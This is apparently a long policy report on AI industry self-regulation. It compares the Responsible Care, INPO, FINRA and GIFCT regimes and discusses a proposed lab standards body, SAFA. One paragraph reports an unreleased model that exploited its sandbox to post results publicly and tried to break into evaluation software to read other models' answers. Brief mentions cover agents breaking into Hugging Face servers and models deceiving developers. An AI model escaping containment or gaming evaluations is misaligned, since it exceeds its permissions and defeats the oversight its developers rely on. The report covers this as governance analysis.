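Staying outside these bodies also has a drawback, since outsiders cannot see what they most need to know. But they can still use the pledges. PauseAI organised the Gemini letter without belonging to any industry body or having access to any model.

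The two strategies can also support each other. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights groups received more outside money as radical ones became prominent, probably because donors wanted an alternative to the radicals. Similarly, a lab may be more willing to admit METR if PauseAI is campaigning to shut down the lab's research. Outside advocates can then use what evaluators publish. The combination works less well if the lab can present its cooperation with one group as a reason to ignore the other.

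### What made leverage work

Baroness Kidron, who signed the Gemini letter, argued that voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent", and the cases support her. Anyone could see that Google had not published a report, so the parliamentarians did not need a leak or a technical expert to make their accusation. OpenAI's promise of computing power was more specific than Google's, but its staff could not point to public evidence of the shortfall, and by the time the press learned about it the team had been disbanded.

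Evidence also helps advocates find allies. The parliamentarians could not fine Google, but they got the attention of national newspapers and magazines, and Google answered them. The press has kept public attention on Altman's pledge at OpenAI, but no official has the power to enforce it. Facebook's broken promises eventually cost it billions because an agency could turn those promises into an order and then punish the company for breaking it.

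An accident can give safety advocates influence when a pledge is too vague to do so. METR's influence at OpenAI probably owed more to the Hugging Face break-in than to any pledge, because the company needed someone whose judgment outsiders would believe. This is uncomfortable for safety advocates, who would rather not wait for an accident to gain access.

The companies have otherwise had to sacrifice little. Google could publish its reports sooner without making a model any safer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed available throughout the dispute. OpenAI's wider monitoring probably took more staff time and computing power, but the company did not have to give up a product. Advocates have so far gained the most when they asked a lab to disclose or check something. Getting a lab to stop would mean asking for something it values much more, and advocates would need evidence that the lab had crossed a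 limit it had stated in advance. Few of the companies' frameworks contain a limit clear enough for advocates to show this.

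## How have industry self-regulators behaved elsewhere?

Self-regulators in other industries have existed long enough for researchers to check what they achieved. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, stockbrokers and social media companies each set one up after a disaster or under pressure from governments. The four bodies differ greatly in what they can do to a member that ignores them.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

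In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

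The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices rather than results. A member had to work to reduce waste, for example, but it chose the size of the reduction and could comply by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had a policy of removing persistent offenders, but it removed none in the programme's first decade.

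King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked without sanctions in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms took part in the program in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal record of toxic releases from factories. Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, they weighted each of 246 chemicals by the size of spill that requires emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated normal emissions for a plant of each size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate, so that large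 plants wouldn't score badly just for being large.

Firms were more likely to join if they were dirtier, larger or better known. From 1990 to 1996, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement, and it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about concluding that membership slowed progress, but more confident that it had not sped progress up. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

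The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but that does not by itself show that Responsible Care worked. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. A dirty company could join for the good name and do little, because outsiders had trouble seeing what it did and the association would not punish it. They suggested that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out how each company behaves.

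The industry's reputation recovered somewhat anyway. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. After Bhopal, an accident at one firm did more harm to other firms' share prices than before. After Responsible Care began, the harm shrank, and it was smaller if the firm that had the accident was a member. Investors may have believed that members were safer, or that the association would be better at calming the public and legislators.

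Some evidence suggests that members were safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year from 1988 to 2001, a reduction of 69%. They used regulatory pressure over pollution to predict who would take part, because safer firms might have been more likely to join, and assumed that this pressure did not affect accidents at a plant. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously than the pollution codes because an explosion destroys their own property.

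By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

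These results give little reason to expect that auditors alone will change what AI labs do. A certifier can confirm that a chemical company has a system for managing pollution without requiring the company to pollute less. Under the White House accord of September 2026, auditors will similarly assess the labs' internal controls, but a lab with good controls could still decide to release a dangerous model.

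### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the owners of every American reactor. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman recalled realising that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at one plant could affect them all. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book on INPO that takes its title from this remark, the political scientist Joseph Rees described the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

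About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at a plant. The team watches plant workers operate and maintain the reactor, interviews them and looks for weaknesses. It compares the plant with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum. Reviewers who run reactors themselves are hard to fool, and they take good ideas back to their own plants.

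INPO then gives the plant a rating, which it does not publish. But once a year the utilities' chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant ranks at the bottom has to face peers whose own companies it puts at risk. A poor rating also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

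The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can fine an operator or close a reactor, backs INPO. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox recount that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

For years INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric over its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and its two top executives soon left. INPO went much further than the chemical association ever did with a member, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

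American reactors ran at about 56% of their capacity in 1980 and 88% in 2000, partly because they had far fewer unplanned shutdowns, and none has melted down since Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience and some weak plants closed. Every utility with a working reactor belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did.

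INPO's secrecy makes it even harder to assess. Campaigners tried to get its reports from the NRC under freedom of information law, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. The judges worried that companies would stop volunteering information if the government released it. The Frontier Model Forum makes much the same argument for keeping its members' warnings private.

INPO and the NRC have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both bodies were inspecting the plant. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996) had counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at one or more plants, with at least 62 plants affected. POGO, a watchdog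 group that campaigns against government failures, blamed the NRC.

INPO and the NRC also work closely together. They jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official nuclear safety report under an international treaty. This cooperation probably helps them spot problems, but it gives the public one less independent judge. On balance, INPO probably made reactors safer, and the best evidence is its power over badly run plants rather than the overall safety trend.

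### Finance: a private body with legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It is a private non-profit, but its power comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves under a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007 the NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

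William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to hold its power over self-regulators in reserve, like a loaded shotgun behind the door, and hoped never to use it. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the SEC later became directly involved. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to approve or change many more of the self-regulators' rules and to review more of their penalties.

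FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people. Almost any firm that sells securities to the public has to belong, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. Members pay FINRA's costs, but its bylaws give people from outside the industry more board seats than people from inside it.

FINRA has its own investigators. Smith (2026), who leads its complex investigations, told Congress that FINRA's role is to support the SEC in overseeing brokers. If a firm misleads its customers, FINRA's staff can bring charges before a panel, which may fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine ever, for failures that included giving customers false information.

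A federal appeals court recently limited FINRA's power to expel firms, finding in a case brought by Alpine Securities that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to do so before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Cato Institute argues that a private regulator that can destroy a company needs close government supervision, but that such supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

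FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, failed badly when its strongest members were the problem. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, the market the NASD owned, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Dealers profit from the gap between their buying and selling prices. By avoiding odd eighths, they kept that gap at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents.

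The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers and had given them too much influence. Fligstein and McAdam would have expected a governance unit to look after its incumbents in this way. It took two professors with access to trading data and a government agency with power over the NASD to stop it. The NASD had to separate its regulatory staff from its market business and spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

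FINRA's independence from the market did not prevent later failures. When Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. FINRA and the NASD had regularly examined his brokerage, though he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside their authority. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. It also found that the NASD had received credible warnings about another huge fraud, run by Allen Stanford, as early as 2003. FINRA then set up an office to detect fraud. The SEC had also missed Madoff's fraud despite repeated tips, so government oversight of a self-regulator does not guarantee that fraud will be caught.

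FINRA is revising its rulebook, and an investor advocate told a House hearing in March 2026 that the revision was a path to "appeasement" of the industry. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026) reported that witnesses generally wanted FINRA to remain independent but also wanted the SEC to oversee it more closely. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026) reported that some lawmakers questioned whether FINRA should exist, and that FINRA was seeking a friendlier relationship with the firms it regulates. A self-regulator that needs its members' support in Congress may find it harder to punish them.

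The record matters for AI because Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). An essay in Lawfare treats nearly a century of supervised self-regulation in finance as a reason to use the same design again. But *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts a self-regulatory organization only as one possible part of AI regulation, and warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. The Nasdaq scandal supports that warning, since the NASD had legal powers over its dealers and still let the strongest of them overcharge the public.

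### Online platforms: a shared database

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, when European governments were threatening to fine platforms that left terrorist material online. It is the most similar of the four bodies to the Frontier Model Forum, because its members are competing technology companies that share warnings.

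They do this mainly through a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. If one company finds a terrorist group's execution video, it can add the hash to the database. Other companies can then check uploads against it without receiving the video, and each decides for itself whether to remove a match. By 2020 the database held about 300,000 hashes.

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. People re-edited the video so often that the companies added more than 800 versions to the database. GIFCT then adopted a procedure for alerting members during an attack, and its founders turned GIFCT into a separate non-profit with its own staff. It also gained an advisory committee of officials, academics and civil society groups, like the one the Frontier Model Forum promised at its launch.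 The committee can only advise, and the companies still control the operating board and pay most of GIFCT's costs.

Outsiders have argued ever since about whether GIFCT is independent, and of whom. In 2020 a group of human rights organisations warned that governments could use it to get lawful speech removed without going to court. The legal scholar evelyn douek called such arrangements "content cartels". If one company adds a harmless video to the database by mistake, several others may also delete it, and the person who posted it may never learn why. Independent researchers cannot freely inspect the database to see how often this happens.

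The companies also had to decide who counted as a terrorist. They began with groups on a United Nations sanctions list, mostly Islamist organisations such as al-Qaeda, so the database left out much far-right material. In 2021 GIFCT widened its scope to include attackers' manifestos, among other things. The Frontier Model Forum's members have a similar power to decide which AI dangers to prioritise.

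No one has studied GIFCT the way King and Lenox studied the chemical industry. A count of hashes measures how much the companies have shared, but not how much terrorist material people still see. The strictest duty came from a law that, since June 2022, has given platforms in the European Union one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order.

### How self-regulators weaken or grow stronger

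A self-regulator's founding rules do not determine how it will behave decades later. *Inside the Velvet Glove*, a paper in *Organization Science*, calls the two directions of change "hollowing" and "fortifying" and links both to how such bodies survive.

The New York Clearing House became ineffective because its strongest members took it over. Manhattan's banks founded it in 1853 to settle payments among themselves, and it arranged emergency loans during panics. Lori Yue, Jiao Luo and Paul Ingram found in *The Failure of Private Regulation* (2013) that by the early twentieth century a few elite banks were using it for their own benefit. They denied outsiders equal access to emergency loans. Some of those outsiders then failed, and the panic spread to the members. AI labs could make the same mistake by keeping safety warnings to themselves.

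The NASD and GIFCT both grew stronger after a public failure, and much of the pressure came from outsiders. Once public attention fades, members have less reason to tolerate an expensive regulator. Responsible Care's certification shows that a body can look stronger on paper without having any measurable effect.

Threats can also backfire. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American factories that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law between 1993 and 2003. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators often inspected them and their competitors, but less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were the least likely to keep their promise. Regulators may therefore get more from self-regulation by inspecting the whole industry often than by extracting promises from companies in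 trouble.

### What separated the strong bodies from the weak

| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA | GIFCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members? | Members themselves, then outside certifiers from 2005 | INPO staff and people from other utilities | FINRA's examiners, with the SEC above them | GIFCT reviews policies, but not each removal |
| What can a member lose? | Its membership | Cheap insurance, its standing among peers and possibly its executives | Money or its whole business | Its membership |
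| Which agency stands behind it? | None that enforces the codes | NRC | SEC | None that enforces its rules |
| What is the record? | No faster pollution cuts, possibly fewer accidents | Much better plant performance, for several reasons | Regular penalties, but some huge frauds missed | Little outside evidence |

INPO and FINRA can both threaten something a member cannot easily do without. A chemical company could leave its association and go on selling chemicals, but a broker that FINRA expels may have to close. Both bodies also employ people with the access and expertise to inspect a member's business. Andrew King later listed similar conditions in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, adding that effective programmes need a way to discuss and revise their rules.

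Antitrust law makes it hard for companies to build such a body on their own. King and Lenox suggest that it helps explain the chemical association's leniency, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats it as the main legal limit on self-regulation of AI. FINRA has much more room to punish competitors because Congress authorised it and the SEC supervises it. INPO solved part of the problem by leaving plant closures to the NRC.

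Frontier AI has an important advantage in having few leading labs, because their chief executives could easily sit in one room and look at a ranking. As with American utilities, an accident at one could also hurt the others. But most of the utilities were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they had little reason to fear an inspector from another utility. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's models would learn a rival's secrets, so the labs would probably have to use independent inspectors, who might know less about how such models work.

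The pace of AI development is another problem. INPO can visit a reactor every two years because the reactor will be much the same when it returns. An AI lab may replace its best model several times between visits, so inspectors would need to be there all the time or focus on how the lab makes decisions. Experience with chemical certification suggests that judging management alone is risky.

Inspectors would also need to know what to measure. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care because factories had to report their emissions in pounds, and they doubted that such a study would be possible in many other industries. AI model safety has no accepted equivalent. A model that refuses every request on a test may still fail against a new jailbreak, and tests may miss the danger from a model that deceives its developers. Without a common measure, a lab with weak safety can more easily use the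 industry's good reputation to avoid scrutiny, and a ranking of labs would mostly start arguments about the method.

Foreign rivals weaken the threat of expulsion. American companies can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it themselves, whereas American households could not buy electricity from a badly run reactor in China. Congress could require anyone who sells frontier AI in the United States to join the self-regulatory body, as it does for brokers. The body would then have leverage over foreign companies that want American customers, but it could not control copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

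## Would a FINRA-style authority for frontier AI be different?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that no law would require anyone to join. They first wanted it to have federal oversight, but that was dropped from the plan over the summer of 2026, while the largest technology companies argued about whether the government should review AI models at all.

### How the idea began

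In May 2026 President Trump called off an executive order on voluntary reviews of powerful new models just before he was due to sign it. Semafor, citing unnamed people, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had talked the White House out of the order, and that OpenAI had supported it. Musk and Meta disputed this, saying that Musk and Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after he dropped the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Sacks reportedly worried that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory, although the draft ruled out any licensing requirement.

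Trump signed an order after all on 2 June. It told agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). But that same month, officials alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos went well beyond voluntary reviews. Export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a new model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal.

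In July OpenAI described how one of its unreleased models had behaved in internal tests. The model had received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, one of which was to use GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI was running it in a sandbox, an environment that blocked access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the result. In another test it tried to break into the evaluation software to see other models' private answers. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. The company concluded that it had to watch an agent's behaviour over a whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps could add up to something malicious.

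OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face's servers that summer. These incidents made a testing body seem more urgent, but the idea predated them, since officials were already intervening in releases because of Mythos.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body like FINRA, under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

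The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities.

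The labs would help write the first tests. Hassabis wanted the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, since a lab that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer. He also suggested the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough.

Altman and Dario Amodei had also recently published proposals, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared with Hassabis's. Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block model releases from the start. Altman preferred an American-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Hassabis's version gave companies the most say and started with the weakest obligations, so it was probably the easiest for a president who opposed licensing to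 accept.

People who seldom agree praised the proposal. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Altman and Musk each called it thoughtful. Kahn reported that even Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Unnamed sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, although it may seem a strange choice for AI safety. It was unclear what the body would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

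### How the government's role disappeared

Zuckerberg discussed the plan with Trump by phone in mid-August, according to a Politico report summarised in The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. An unnamed senior White House official said that Zuckerberg had opposed the plan. But another unnamed person said that Trump had placed the call, and that Zuckerberg had not asked the president to change his position, only to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment. Zuckerberg himself wrote in an August essay that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China.

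Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objected in public. In July he suggested that people who raise fears about AI might gain from the resulting rules, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). He named no company, and Nvidia supplies chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September he urged the G20 governments not to base AI rules on theoretical harms, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*. Nvidia sells to almost everyone who builds AI, so it has a commercial reason to want many developers and few delays.

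By August, Sacks was calling the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He preferred a body like the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary film ratings, and argued that its standards had prevented more intrusive government action. Advocates of self-regulation rarely cite this so openly as a benefit.

On 4 August the administration showed companies a draft of its voluntary framework for testing models, but it had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders would therefore be unable to tell whether a participating company had met the standard.

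The draft executive order for the new regulator then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, puts more weight on opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Both explanations may be right, because opposition from two powerful executives would have strengthened the doubters among Trump's officials.

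According to the same summary, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. If the unnamed sources are right, officials had asked for self-regulation, and the three companies may have had no other option.

### What SAFA would do

The companies had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Sources told CNN that Hassabis's essay had prompted the discussions (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

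Unnamed people who spoke to The Information later that month are the only source for the more specific details, including the name SAFA and the plan to launch without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

SAFA would reportedly have four main tasks:

- Support outside testing of models before companies deploy them.
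- Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards.
- Decide who is qualified to audit models and labs.

The third task could fix a weakness in the earlier pledges. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro arose because Google's promise did not specify when a release counted. A SAFA standard could count the deadline for safety documents from the day anyone outside the company can use the model. That would settle when the documents were due, though Google could still miss the deadline.

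The fourth task, deciding which auditors are qualified, may come too late for the first auditors. The companies that signed Trump's September accord are supposed to hire outside evaluators by 31 December 2026. If SAFA opens in 2027, they will have chosen their auditors by then, and SAFA may be reluctant to reject a firm that one of its founders already employs.

| | Hassabis's proposal | The administration's plan | SAFA |
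|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | His own essay | Unnamed sources | OpenAI confirmed the talks; unnamed sources gave the details |
| Government oversight | Federal | The SEC | None |
| Money | Mostly from industry | Unclear | Not known |
| Testing before release | By the new body, with federal agencies for security risks | Unclear | By outside testers, and possibly by SAFA |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, once the tests become mandatory | Unclear | Undecided |

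### What the founders have not decided

Nobody has said what would happen to a lab that broke SAFA's rules. FINRA can expel a broker from the business because federal law requires brokers to belong to it. SAFA could presumably expel a member too, but the member could keep selling its models.

The working group also hasn't decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models. According to 李, some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to supplement its tests. The administration replaced its first choice to direct CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A well-funded SAFA might do better work, but officials might then let CAISI decline, and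 the government would depend on the labs' own body to learn what their models can do.

Membership is also unsettled. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA itself would write.

Suppose SAFA uses a test scored out of 100 and reviews any model that scores above 85. The founders' best models score 90 and the best open-weight model scores 80, so only the founders face a review. A year later, those scores have risen to 97 and 88. If the threshold stays at 85, the open-weight developer must submit to a review that its competitors designed. If SAFA raises the threshold to 95, the developer remains exempt, although its new model is nearly as capable as the ones SAFA thought worth reviewing a year earlier. Critics could call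 keeping the threshold protectionist and raising it reckless. Hassabis wanted the thresholds to keep pace with the technology, which points towards raising it.

### The people reportedly under consideration

The names suggested for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser also come from unnamed sources. The working group had not approached some of the people on the list, and it was unclear whether all of them were still being considered.

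Most of those considered for leadership are known for their political connections. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and then advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. The companies had reportedly approached him about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The other candidates were Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The list suggests the founders want someone who can talk to either party in Washington.

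The proposed scientific advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, are a different kind of choice. Barnes founded and runs METR, which has published findings that were awkward for OpenAI. Christiano helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback and later worked on AI safety for the US government. Both have thought for years about how advanced AI might deceive its developers, and either could tell a serious test from a superficial one.

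They would also bring conflicts of interest. Barnes runs an organisation that assesses AI labs and would be advising the body that decides who may audit them. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, so he has ties to one of SAFA's founders and to the government centre whose work SAFA might take over. SAFA could have them step aside from certain decisions, but few people with their expertise are free of such ties.

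The advisers' influence would depend on their powers. An adviser who could choose the tests and publish a dissent could put pressure on a lab, while one who only commented on drafts would mostly improve SAFA's reputation. Barnes or Christiano could still resign in protest, which would embarrass the founders, but each could do that only once. The Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board when it launched and later stopped mentioning it. Until SAFA gives its advisers defined powers, they are better described as lending it credibility, especially as some of the people listed may not know they have been named.

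### The arguments for and against

The law professor Kevin Frazier makes a strong case for private expertise in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He argues that the government knows less about AI than the labs do, that ordinary rulemaking is too slow, and that hurried interventions can be arbitrary. The events of June support his point about hurried interventions. He adds that other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the US government.

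Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, are less sure about that. They expect American allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. They were writing in July about a body under the SEC, so their objection applies even more strongly to SAFA, which would have no government backing.

They compare labs that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose separating three jobs. Only money from outside the AI industry would pay for writing the standards. The labs could fund testing tools that every evaluator would use. Institutions with a record of public service would evaluate the models, for example RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, together with the Center for Democracy &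 Technology, which defends civil liberties. SAFA, as reported, would combine writing standards with accrediting auditors, and perhaps with testing.

Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. At present, a lab usually decides what an evaluator may see with each release. Their proposal would make it harder for a lab to punish a critical report by shutting the evaluator out. Their recommendation to certify companies' processes instead of particular models is less convincing. Outside certification of management systems had no discernible effect on pollution or accidents in the chemical industry, although models do change too quickly for a single test to mean much.

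Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads the safety organisation LawZero, understood the practical reasons for starting with voluntary reviews. But he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear plan for making the reviews mandatory. Hassabis had at least described a plan for making them mandatory. There are no reports that SAFA's founders have a plan for either a law or a deadline. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, criticised the idea of labs policing themselves, as Stan noted.

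Smaller rivals worry more about who would control the rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the labs deciding who writes them. In July two dozen companies and organisations had signed a letter, posted by Huang, against "premature restrictions on open models", according to CTech. Tom's Hardware noted that the model developers among them, including Meta, Mistral and Reflection, all publish weights already. The letter was about possible legal restrictions, and SAFA could not ban anything. But if customers or officials came to expect SAFA's approval, a developer without it could lose business even though the scheme was voluntary. Hassabis's offer of seats for open-source representatives would partly answer Gomez, but the reports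 about SAFA do not mention any.

An unnamed person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a simpler objection, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another institution. The three founders of SAFA already belong to an institution with a very similar purpose.

### The constitutional problem

Giving a private body real power would raise a legal problem that SAFA avoids because it has no such power. According to Legal Theory Blog, Frazier warns that the case for delegation is incomplete because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may underestimate.

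The main barrier is the private nondelegation doctrine. Congress may let a private organisation help write or enforce rules, but a government agency must keep authority over it. In 2020, for example, Congress authorised a private body to write national safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court found this unconstitutional in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the rules, and Congress then gave the commission that power. FINRA's power to expel firms has faced a related challenge.

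If an AI body could keep a model off the American market, a government agency would probably have to be able to rewrite the body's rules and promptly review its decisions. The agency would need AI experts to do this properly, and the government's shortage of them was one of the main reasons for delegating. Congress could not easily avoid this problem by requiring companies to follow whatever standards SAFA adopts, since that would hand lawmaking to SAFA's members.

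### How to measure a limit

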